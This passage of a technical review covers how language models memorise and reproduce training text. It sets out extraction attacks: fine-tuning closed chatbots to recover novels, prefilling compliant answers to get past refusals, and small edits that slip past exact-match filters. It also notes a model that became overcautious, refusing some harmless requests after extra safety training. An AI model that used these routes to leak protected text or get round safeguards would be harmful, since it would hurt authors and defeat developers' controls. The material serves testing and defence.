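A developer can test its own model much more thoroughly because it has the training data, the next-token probabilities and the base version. The extraction rates that developers such as Google and Meta publish are hard to interpret without knowing which version the developer tested and in what format. If other chat models behave like GPT-3.5 Turbo, a low rate for a chat model may only show that it rarely continues a plain prefix.

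The developer's choice of test texts also matters. An average over random training passages can hide a few heavily memorised works, as it would for Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book, so it would be of little use to a publisher worried about one bestseller.

Nasr and colleagues argue that the original base model behind GPT-3.5 Turbo might not have been hard to audit, but OpenAI never released it. A developer that doesn't want to release its base model could still test it and the chatbot on the same passages and matched controls, then publish both sets of results. Outsiders could then see how much the base model had memorised and how much of that the chatbot reproduced in the test.

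## Fine-tuning as a test, and the dispute over its results

A tester who suspects that safety training has only hidden a text can train the model a little further and see whether it then reproduces the text. OpenAI and Google have let customers fine-tune some of their closed models, so outsiders can run this test. The largest study of this kind reported that fine-tuned models reproduced most of the words of several novels, but how much of that was memorised is disputed.

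### Why new training can bring back old text

When given a description of a scene, an assistant usually writes its own version, because its later training rewarded such replies. Fine-tuning on a few thousand new examples can change this habit. If each example pairs a request with a page from a novel, the model learns to reply in the prose of novels. The most likely next words may then come from a novel it has memorised.

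The chain rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model starts its reply with a passage's opening words with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, finishes the passage with probability 0.5. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, the whole passage becomes 500 times as likely, although the model has learned nothing new about it.

The test works only if the fine-tuning examples don't contain the text. A model can't learn the wording of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* from Haruki Murakami's novels, so if a model fine-tuned on Murakami writes several hundred words of Atwood that weren't in the prompt, those words must have been in its weights before fine-tuning. In that case, safety training had hidden the passage, in the sense defined earlier, rather than removed it.

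Fine-tuning changes the model, so a passage reproduced after fine-tuning isn't evidence that the public chatbot would produce it. If the fine-tuned model fails to reproduce the passage, the original may still have it memorised, since the new training may have reinforced the wrong behaviour or overwritten part of the memorised text.

In their 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues had already fine-tuned commercial chatbots back into models that simply continue text, and recovered memorised snippets of at least 50 tokens. In the newer study, researchers prompted the models for much more text without giving them any opening words from the books.

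### Eighty-one books from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the original pages. They chose this task because commercial writing assistants do something similar. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who deleted passages from training data.)

The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarised each excerpt in about half its length, naming the characters and keeping the order of the sentences. Each fine-tuned model then received summaries from books that were not in its fine-tuning data and wrote 100 outputs for each excerpt.

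The test covered 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning examples came from other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, the examples came only from Murakami's works.

The main measure is coverage, which the project page for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* calls BMC@5. Software looks for every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book. It then discards words that belong to a five-word run in the prompt, and keeps what is left of a match only if at least five words remain. Finally, it pools the matches from all the outputs:

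coverage = words of the book inside at least one remaining match ÷ all words in the book

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36 per cent and never copied more than 26 words in a row. It followed the plot in its own words rather than refusing the requests. Across the three fine-tuned models, average coverage was 35.24 per cent for books by the same author as the examples and 48.54 per cent for books by other authors.

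The table gives results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami. The last two columns count spans copied within a single output.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest span (words) | Spans over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.86% | 91.88% | 394 | 249 |
| *Twilight* | 9.93% | 85.92% | 462 | 899 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.79% | 79.15% | 467 | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.26% | 72.25% | 425 | 551 |
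| *The Client* | 7.71% | 47.16% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.19% | 42.95% | 17 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues summarise results like those for *Coraline* and *Twilight* by saying that models reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. But coverage was 47 per cent for *The Client*, even though the longest span had only 20 words.

### The case for memorisation

The effect of fine-tuning depended little on whose books supplied the examples, which suggests that it did more than teach a model to imitate one author. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, and the coverage figures were almost the same as with Murakami (a correlation of 0.98). Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels also worked about as well as training on Murakami's when the researchers tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

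Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had far less effect. The researchers think this is because the models had seen Woolf's and Murakami's books during their original training but not the machine-written stories, so only the books restored access to what the models had stored. They cite Kotha and Liang, who found that repeating some of the original training data during fine-tuning revives earlier knowledge, even when the new task is unrelated.

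The base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B are both public, so the researchers could compare coverage of the same books at three stages. Coverage reached 92.0 per cent for the base model, fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent after instruction training, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent after fine-tuning on Murakami. The pattern also held for two French novels, although the fine-tuning examples were in English.

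This is close to the comparison of base and safety-trained models that could show whether refusals to recite are shallow. But it does not isolate refusals, because an instruction-trained model can score low without refusing if it writes its own version of the scene, as GPT-4o did.

The models also copied text that the prompt had not asked for. Among copied spans longer than 20 words, 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's, 21.1 per cent of Gemini's and 14.3 per cent of DeepSeek's came from excerpts of the same book other than the one summarised in the prompt. One excerpt of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. These unrequested excerpts tended to resemble the one summarised, so Liu and colleagues proposed that models store memorised passages as a network of related meanings. Even if that proposal is wrong, the spans are good evidence of memorisation, because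 a summary of one scene is unlikely to contain the exact wording of another.

Popular books tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.704 between coverage and the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads. One possible explanation is that the models had seen more copies of popular books, or more quotations from them, though some bestsellers may also be easier to predict. The unmodified GPT-4o scored about 12 per cent on *Fifty Shades of Grey* and under 4 per cent on Ted Chiang's *Stories of Your Life and Others*.

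Coverage was similar across the three companies' models too, with correlations of at least 0.90 between any two, and the models tended to reproduce the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries, which could lead them to produce some of the same short phrases without memorisation.

### How a five-word match can arise without memorisation

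In September 2026, a critic of the study argued that its coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorisation. The critic said that five words are too few, the summaries may supply the words, and the researchers tested only books the models could have seen.

An invented sentence shows how the first two problems combine. Suppose a novel that the model has never seen contains this sentence of 16 words:

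*At nightfall the lamplighter climbed down to the harbour wall and counted his nine brass keys.*

The summary in the prompt reads:

*At dusk the lamplighter goes down to the harbour, climbs onto the wall and counts his keys.*

One output contains the words "when he climbed down to the harbour wall and leaned against it". Seven consecutive words, from "climbed" to "and", match the novel. The longest run this match shares with the summary is four words, "down to the harbour", so the software discards nothing.

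Another output begins "Slowly the lamplighter climbed down to the harbour steps", which gives a second match of seven words, from "the lamplighter" to "harbour". Together the two matches form a nine-word block that neither output contains in full and that makes up 56 per cent of the 16-word sentence. The model had no information about the novel beyond its summary.

There are many chances for this to happen, because with 100 outputs for each excerpt the models wrote about a hundred times the length of each book, and one match is enough to count a word as covered. According to the critic, the code released with the study also included an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order, which would make such matches more likely. The other two models apparently had no such instruction, so their scores are not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's.

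The study's "longest memorised block" also pools matches from many outputs. It reached 3,761 words for *The Hunger Games*, but the longest span that GPT-4o copied from the book in a single output was 467 words.

A verbatim match usually requires at least about 37 words. In 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent, although the researchers recorded no copied span of more than 20 words. They may have missed some copying, because the released code looks for long spans only by comparing each output with its own excerpt. It would not record a 40-word span copied from another chapter. Still, coverage can be high where the study offers no strong evidence of copying.

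### How much of the coverage comes from long matches

Liu and colleagues do not cite the critique in the current version of their paper, but the paper now includes several analyses relevant to it. One is a breakdown of match lengths, which the critic had said was missing. It assigns each covered word to the longest match that includes it.

| Length of match | Share of coverage, same author | Share of coverage, other authors |
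|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Most of the average coverage therefore comes from matches of fewer than ten words. Spans of at least 50 words cover, on average, roughly 2.7 per cent of a book by another author (5.6 per cent of the average coverage of 48.54 per cent) and about 0.6 per cent of a book by the same author.

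The models had memorised a few books much more heavily than average. Spans of more than 50 words covered 68.9 per cent of *Coraline* for GPT-4o, 43.6 per cent of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and 41.6 per cent of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* for Gemini. These figures are lower than the headline ones but are much stronger evidence of memorisation.

Discarding every short match would be too strict. A model that copies a page with a small change in every line produces many short matches, which are evidence of memorisation when they occur together and in the right order. Near-verbatim recall joins neighbouring matches for this reason, whereas the coverage measure accepts a five-word match on its own, wherever it occurs.

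Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries supplied the words that the models reproduced. On average, a summary contained 19.6 per cent of the content words in its excerpt and 57.4 per cent of the proper nouns. They compared this overlap with the longest match that each model produced for each excerpt, across 73,170 cases. No correlation was above 0.09, so they conclude that the summaries do not explain the extraction.

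The result supports their case for long spans. It provides little evidence about matches of five to nine words, which make up most of the coverage, because the researchers analysed only the longest match for each excerpt. They also produced every summary in the same way. If nearly all the summaries contain enough names and events to produce short matches, small differences between them may have little effect.

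### The controls and the missing unseen books

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. They first compared each of 30 books directly with three unrelated ones, and average coverage was 0.90 per cent. They then compared each book with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for the unrelated books. Coverage rose to 11.10 per cent, still far below the averages of 35.24 and 48.54 per cent.

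However, these outputs came from summaries of other books, so they lacked the characters, places and events that could help a model match the tested book by rearranging its summary. The 11.10 per cent is therefore a baseline for matches on common phrases, and does not account for matches that come from the summary.

It is also higher than the unmodified GPT-4o's average of about 7 per cent on the same 30 books, even though GPT-4o had the correct summaries. The two figures come from different sets of models, but they suggest that fine-tuning on novels makes a model's prose share more short phrases with novels in general, so part of the rise in coverage after fine-tuning may not come from memorisation.

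The experiment with machine-written stories raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues describe its result as "near-zero extraction", but coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was not close to zero.

| Model | Coverage, artificial stories | Longest span (words) | Coverage, Murakami | Longest span (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18 | 72.25% | 425 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 64 | 70.75% | 326 |
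| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 | 50.60% | 244 |

"Near-zero" fairly describes GPT-4o's long spans. But if 19.4 per cent coverage also counts as near-zero in this experiment, a similar figure in another experiment can't count as evidence that a model memorised a fifth of a book. Some of the main results are no higher than 19.4 per cent, and higher coverage doesn't always include long spans. After fine-tuning on Zadie Smith's other books, Gemini's coverage of her novel *On Beauty* was 27.98 per cent, with no recorded span of more than 20 words.

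The artificial stories don't provide a false-positive rate either, because the models had probably seen *The Handmaid's Tale* in training. The spans of 64 and 90 words are long enough to suggest real memorisation, so the true false-positive rate for that novel could be lower than these figures. The critic adds that real novels may be better practice than artificial stories for turning a summary into literary prose, which would raise coverage without restoring access to memorised text.

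### What the procedure would cost

Liu and colleagues do not report the cost of their experiments. The critic estimated that GPT-4o's outputs alone cost about $11,500 at OpenAI's discounted batch prices, or roughly $140 per book. The critic assumed 100,000 tokens per book and about 2 million requests. The paper's numbers imply about 2.4 million requests per model, so the true cost was probably higher.

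At a similar cost, Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in order. The plot-summary method produces scattered fragments mixed with invented text. Someone using it would need the book to write the summaries, identify the genuine fragments and put them in order.

That is a strong objection to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that users could extract substitutes for the books "with little effort", but it is irrelevant to whether the models memorised the text. A tester who already owns the book can use it for the summaries and the comparison.

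### An experiment that could settle it

Both sides accept that the long spans are real. A model can't produce 400 consecutive words of a novel by rearranging a summary half that length, and the critic says that even a 200-word span would be practically impossible to explain this way. Both sides also agree that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text that a chatbot would not otherwise produce. They disagree about the coverage percentages, and therefore about how many of the 81 books the models had memorised to any great extent.

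The missing experiment is to repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training cutoffs, with the same fine-tuned models, the same method of writing summaries, 100 outputs per excerpt and the same software to count matches. The newer novels that Cooper and colleagues used as controls include natural counterparts to two of the tested books, *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Hunger Games*. Each newer novel would be suitable for any model whose training data ended before the novel was published.

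If coverage of unseen novels were about 12 per cent, most of the reported coverage would probably reflect memorisation. If it were about 40 per cent, the average results would not be evidence of memorisation, and *The Client*, at 47 per cent, would be a doubtful case. *Coraline* would stand out either way. Reporting coverage of unseen novels by match length would also show how long a match must be before it rarely occurs without memorisation.

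By the critic's estimate, running one unseen novel through the fine-tuned GPT-4o would cost little more than $140. Testers could also avoid word matching by using an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B. They could compute the probability it assigns to passages from seen and unseen books before and after the same fine-tuning, and check whether the probability rises more for the seen books.

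## Reducing regurgitation and testing again

Developers can reduce regurgitation at every stage, from collecting the training data to checking each reply before the user sees it. Early measures limit what a model memorises, while most later ones only limit what it outputs. After those later measures, the model can still reproduce memorised text if someone finds a different prompt or trains it a little further.

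### Removing duplicates before training

Repetition is a main cause of memorisation, so most developers search their training data for repeated text and delete the extra copies. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on software for finding duplicates, reports that Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. It also gives exact duplication rates of 6.7 per cent for C4, a collection of web pages, and 18.6 per cent for RealNews, a collection of news articles.

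Models trained without duplicates also tend to do better on new text, so the main drawback is the computation needed to remove them. *Beyond the Black Box* describes this computation as the main obstacle to deduplicating collections of trillions of tokens.

The method often fails on copies that aren't quite identical. *Merlin* cites a 2024 study by Shilov and colleagues in which each altered copy added about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. In the deletion experiments described earlier, including the one in *Train Once, Answer All*, models could still complete many sequences after researchers had removed every exact copy. A search for near-duplicates would catch more, but parts of a popular novel would also remain in quotations and reviews that a developer may want to keep.

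Developers repeat some training documents deliberately. Google gives better sources more weight in the training mixture for its Gemma 2 models, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a single document can appear in that mixture up to seven times. A developer who removes duplicates from the raw collection should therefore also check how often each document appears in the final mixture.

### Limiting what each text can teach the model

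A developer can also change the training. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training objective, so the model receives those tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. Suppose one token in 25 is left out, and the model predicts each of these correctly with a probability of 0.3. A 50-token suffix contains two such tokens, so the chance of an exact copy is at most 9 per cent, however well the model has memorised the rest.

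*Apertus* (2025) reports on two open models trained this way, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into the training data up to 128 times and later prompted the models with as many as 5,000 tokens of each. The output overlapped with the original by about 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale, the same as for Gutenberg texts not used in training. The score also counts inexact copies, so this result is stronger than a lack of exact matches would be.

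Goldfish loss has no mathematical guarantee against memorisation. It works only if the software leaves out the same tokens in every copy of a passage. Otherwise, the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another, which could happen when copies differ slightly. The Apertus developers also saw signs that the model memorised passages more strongly when they were inserted earlier in training.

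Differential privacy guarantees that leaving out any one record would barely change the probability of any model the training method might produce. A number called ε sets the limit, so that including the record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a very small allowance called δ.

The software caps how far each training sequence can move the weights in one step, then adds random noise. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

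Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. Its guarantee has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one of those sequences contains a random six-digit code. A model trained without the sequence would guess the code about once in a million attempts. VaultGemma's chance, averaged over possible codes and training runs, is at most about e² (7.4) times as high, or 7.4 in a million.

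Differential privacy is the only remedy in this section whose guarantee covers prompts that nobody has tried yet. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, processing the output of a private method can't weaken its guarantee unless the processing uses the protected data again. A new lead-in, a different decoding rule or further training on unrelated text therefore can't weaken it.

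But VaultGemma's guarantee applies to single sequences, and repeated sequences are counted separately. For a code that appears in seven sequences, the limit rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is no protection for a code with a million possible values. A novel fills more than a hundred sequences, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance for a whole book.

The measured results are better than the guarantee requires. The developers ran the standard 50-token test on about a million training samples and found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even when they allowed edits to 10 per cent of the suffix. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. Because the samples were chosen at random, the test could still have missed a few heavily memorised works.

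The table gives scores on three standard tests, with a 2019 model, GPT-2, for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (no privacy guarantee) | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The gap between the two Gemma models somewhat overstates the performance lost to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. The largest proportional loss is in general knowledge, as expected, because the method treats rare facts and rare secrets alike.

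Private training also requires more computation and much larger batches, and is less stable, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement. Each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, for a total of roughly 53 trillion tokens to train a very small model. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as Google's proof that private training works at production scale, and no larger successor seems to have appeared.

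Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning takes less compute. It protects the fine-tuning data, such as a company's customer records, but not anything the model memorised earlier or the text of later prompts. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned a small model with differential privacy and could still identify all 1,500 new test prompts from the model's hidden states.

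### Suppressing memorised text after training

When a developer discovers memorised text in a finished model, training a new one is usually too expensive. The developer can instead use unlearning, which means training the existing model to make that text less probable. This is hard to do without damaging the rest of what the model has learned.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared many such methods. On a small language model built for these tests, an unlearning method called NPO stopped all exact reproduction but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's perplexity rose from 57.73 to 229.45, which means that the average probability it gave the correct next token fell from about one in 58 to about one in 229.

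Zhang and colleagues' own method tries to intervene only where recall happens:

1. For each token in some training text, compare the model's probability with that of a reference model that has seen less of the text. In the lamplighter example, "nine" has a probability of 0.90 in the model that memorised the sentence and 0.02 in the other, so it stands out. A word that both models find easy does not.
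2. From the hidden states at the tokens that stand out, calculate one direction that detects recall and another that makes the memorised token less probable.
3. While the model is generating text, measure each hidden state along the first direction. If the result passes a threshold, shift the hidden state along the second direction. Otherwise leave it alone.

Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10 per cent of tokens accounted for 30 to 89 per cent of the total advantage over the reference model. Correcting a few positions can therefore disrupt a whole passage. The table shows the effect on Pythia 6.9B.

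| Method | Test sequences reproduced exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 6.96% | 29.15 |
| Dura | 14.65% | 23.34 |
| Act | 30.30% | 18.34 |
| Slim | 33.46% | 18.90 |

The new method suppressed the most text but raised perplexity by half. Two older pruning methods, Act and Slim, cut reproduction by about two-thirds while slightly lowering perplexity, though Zhang and colleagues don't mention them when discussing these results. A developer who can't accept a large rise in perplexity might prefer one of the older methods. All these figures count only exact copies under greedy decoding, so a passage counts as suppressed even if only one token changes.

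The method did less well on frequently repeated personal data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on personal records and measured how many it reproduced in full. For records seen three times, the method cut the share from 77 to 1 per cent, but the model's score on a separate usefulness test fell from 0.610 to 0.220. The model still reproduced 84 per cent of the records seen eight times. A more cautious version, which waits for two detections in a row, reduced usefulness less but had no effect on the records seen eight times.

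This method leaves the weights unchanged, so it hides memorised text without removing it. That may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the correction.

### When a test of unlearning misleads

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates tests of unlearning because the unwanted text may disappear from the final answer but remain in the reasoning. This would suggest, though not prove, that the weights still hold the text and only the answer has changed.

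Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested that conclusion in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on biographies of 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, then used NPO to make it unlearn the answers but not the reasoning. Before unlearning, when given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model included the complete phrase in every answer. Afterwards, it did so in 60 per cent of the answers and 83 per cent of the reasoning texts.

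The researchers then kept the weights the same and replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence. The share of answers containing the phrase fell from 60 to 37 per cent, and with no reasoning at all it fell to 20 per cent. When they repeated the experiment from a different random starting point, the replacement had the opposite effect, and nearly every answer contained the phrase. Because the result depends heavily on what comes just before the answer, a gap between reasoning and answer does not prove whether the weights still contain the text.

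Li and colleagues also supplied the true text token by token and checked whether each next token was the model's first choice. The two matched at least 90 per cent of the time, even in the condition where only 20 per cent of answers contained the whole phrase. A fall in exact matches can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. The researchers treat this result as a check on the first measurement, not as proof of memory, because they didn't run the same test with mismatched openings or with authors the model had never seen.

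In a second model, unlearning had failed completely and every answer still contained the phrase, but the measured leakage from the reasoning was only 8 per cent. In most replies, the model had stopped marking where its reasoning ended, so the software wrongly recorded the reasoning as empty. Reading a sample of the raw outputs would have exposed the fault.

### Refusals that survive a prefilled answer

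A developer may leave the text in the weights and train the model to refuse more reliably. Ordinary refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to give the model several independent ways to refuse, so that one still works if another fails. They find the direction in the model's hidden states that most strongly triggers a refusal, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, keeping all the earlier directions blocked.

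They tested the result on five models by starting each reply to a harmful request with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Averaged across models and lengths, the share of harmful replies fell from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent. It was at most 5.5 per cent for three of the models, but stayed between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Yet six attacks that changed only the user's message succeeded least often against Llama 3, at an average of 0.5 per cent, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have thought it the safest of the five.

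The extra training takes little compute, but some models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gemma 2 9B answered all 50 such requests before the training and 38 of them afterwards.

Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need training specifically on prefilled answers. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B this way, using Qi and colleagues' method of training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The trained model gave harmful replies to 0.6 per cent of requests with prefilled answers, compared with 68.5 to 81.5 per cent for the original. The full SafeThinker system also sorts requests by risk and sometimes combines the two models' predictions. It did slightly worse on this test, at 3.3 to 5.5 per cent, but better against some other attacks. Its scores for ordinary usefulness fell only slightly.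 The two studies used different requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, instead train a model on the answers of an invented character with sound values. They report that this makes the model more resistant to prefilled answers than ordinary safety training does, with fewer needless refusals.

All three studies measured how models respond to harmful requests, not requests for memorised text, which a model may not recognise as something to refuse. Before relying on such training to prevent regurgitation, a developer would need to add requests for protected text to the training examples and then test the model on books that those examples don't cover.

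### Blocking prefilled answers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent users from writing the start of the model's reply. Anthropic has done this since it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that the model does not support prefilled answers. By April, Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) described the same restriction for all Claude models from version 4.6 on, including those offered through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The rule can change between model versions, so testers should check the current documentation for each model.

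The restriction removes one powerful lead-in with few drawbacks, although customers who used prefilled answers to control the format of a reply need another method. It does not affect text in the user's own message, such as the plain requests to continue a book that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Developers also cannot enforce it on open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls all the text it receives.

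### Filtering the output

An output filter compares the model's reply with a collection of protected text and blocks or changes any match. It works without retraining the model, and the operator can add a book to the collection on the day a publisher complains. But the filter protects only the text in the collection, and only in products that use it.

The simplest filters look for exact matches above a certain length. Suppose a filter blocks any run of six or more words from the invented sentence "The lamplighter of Orrin Quay kept nine brass keys". It stops the original. But if the model writes "held" instead of "kept", the longest matching run is five words and the sentence passes, although eight of its nine words are unchanged. With a limit of 50 tokens, a copy with one token changed in every 50 would pass, even though 98 per cent of its tokens match the original.

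A model can make such changes without being asked to, as Llama 2 70B did with spacing and punctuation in *The Great Gatsby*. Ignoring spaces, punctuation and capital letters would catch many of these changes, but not a changed word. Ippolito and colleagues argued in the title of a 2023 paper, cited in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, that preventing verbatim output "gives a false sense of privacy".

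A filter can also work during generation, by blocking the token that would complete a match. The model then picks the next most likely token, but if the passage is strongly memorised, it may return to the original wording a word or two later. The result is a near-exact copy, which an exact-match test would count as a success for the filter.

Lowering the length limit catches more copying but also blocks more text that wasn't copied, since short phrases recur in unrelated texts. A filter that joins neighbouring matches, as near-verbatim recall does, can catch copies with small changes without blocking every stock phrase. A length limit won't catch passwords and telephone numbers, because they are shorter than any sensible limit. An operator needs a separate list of those secrets or a rule that recognises their format, though a format rule will also block numbers that are meant to be public.

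### Designing the retest

A remedy for regurgitation has to pass a test that its developers didn't use to build it. If they train a model to refuse a set of prompts and then test it on the same ones, a good result may show only that the model has learned to recognise those prompts.

The test should use the same texts before and after the remedy, because a different selection might contain less memorised material. It also helps to leave some memorised passages untreated. If only the treated passages become less probable, the developer has dealt with those passages but not with the general problem.

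The control texts should stay the same too, but the tester has to score them again with the new model. Suppressing memorised text can lower the probability of all prose, and a threshold from the old model would then make the remedy look more effective than it is.

The retest should use the original lead-ins and a new set that the remedy's designers have not seen. New ones might start at a different point in the passage, use a longer or shorter prefix, name the work, or move from the chat format to plain text. If the product retrieves documents, some lead-ins should include a retrieved document. If the interface allows a prefilled answer, the tester should try that too.

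The tester should record probabilities as well as outputs, token by token if possible. In this invented example, a developer tests 200 memorised passages and 200 matched controls before and after a remedy. The last row takes each text's highest score from any lead-in and applies a threshold set to give a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

| Measure | Memorised passages, before | Memorised passages, after | Controls, before | Controls, after |
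|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced with the original lead-ins | 160 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reproduced with the new lead-ins | 150 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability above the threshold | 190 | 170 | 1 | 1 |

The remedy has hidden most of the passages but removed few of them, since 170 of the 200 still stand out from unseen text in the last row. The second row shows that users can still extract much of the text. On the first row alone, the remedy seems to have eliminated 97.5 per cent of the copying. Lead-ins for the controls need to be chosen in the same way as those for the passages, because taking the best of several scores raises the result even for text the model has never seen.

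Probabilities far below those of the controls are also a warning sign. They suggest that the model has learned to avoid those passages, which it can do only if it still distinguishes them from other text.

Some remedies take effect before or during training. Training a full-sized model both with and without such a remedy would cost too much, but planting invented documents in the data can help test it. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on some invented documents and held back others. The models learned to complete the documents they had trained on, but completed almost none of the others at any stage. A developer could plant some documents once, some several times and some in slightly altered copies, then see which ones the remedy stops the model from reproducing.

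Outside testers have less access than developers. They should test for both exact and near-exact copies and report how many attempts they made. Companies can also prevent them from repeating a test by retiring a model or restricting its settings. Since 19 February 2026, Anthropic's API has rejected all requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that reproduced most of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a user changes the temperature, so testers can't select greedy decoding. Only the developer can run the full retest on models like these.

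## Ordinary use and evidence in court

A test with carefully chosen lead-ins can show that a model is able to reproduce a text, but not how often the text reaches people who weren't looking for it. Evaluators distinguish a model's capability (what it can do when someone tries to bring it out) from its propensity (what it tends to do with a given kind of input). The distinction matters in court because companies accused of copying often reply that only contrived prompts produce copies.

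### Prompts that contain no training text

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured both in the same models, using a framework they call PROPME. They chose three base models whose complete training data are public, so that they could search the data for every output:

- Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
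- DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile.
- OLMo 3 32B was trained on Dolma 3, a collection of mostly web text.

The researchers tried five kinds of prompt. The first was only the marker that opens a document, and the second added one common word, such as "The". The third was an everyday sentence written by volunteers, and the fourth was a sentence from an unseen source that resembled the training data. The fifth was the usual extraction test, the first 50 tokens of a training document. They discarded any sentence that occurred in the training data, since it would have acted as an exact prefix. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences.

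The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. Each figure comes from about 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens.

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
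| Sentence resembling the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Training prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Natural sentences rarely led to long copies. The researchers also adapted near-verbatim recall to short outputs, dividing the number of matching words by the length of the output instead of the length of a book. On that measure, training prefixes scored between 4 and 57 times as high as natural sentences.

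To compare ordinary prompts with prefixes, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

propensity = rate with ordinary prompts ÷ (rate with ordinary prompts + rate with training prefixes)

A score of 0.5 means both kinds of prompt produce equal recall, and a lower score means prefixes produce more. For example, DFM Decoder's near-verbatim recall of Common Pile was 0.0061 with everyday sentences and 0.026 with prefixes, so its propensity was 0.0061 ÷ 0.0321, or 0.19. For Dynaword, the two values were 0.0008 and 0.046, so the propensity was 0.017.

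The score depends heavily on what counts as a copy. Some of DFM Decoder's matches with Common Pile were complete but very short replies, such as "Thank you!". When the researchers counted only outputs with a 50-token match, the scores for everyday sentences were 0.049 for Common Pile and 0.035 for Dynaword, so most of the difference disappeared.

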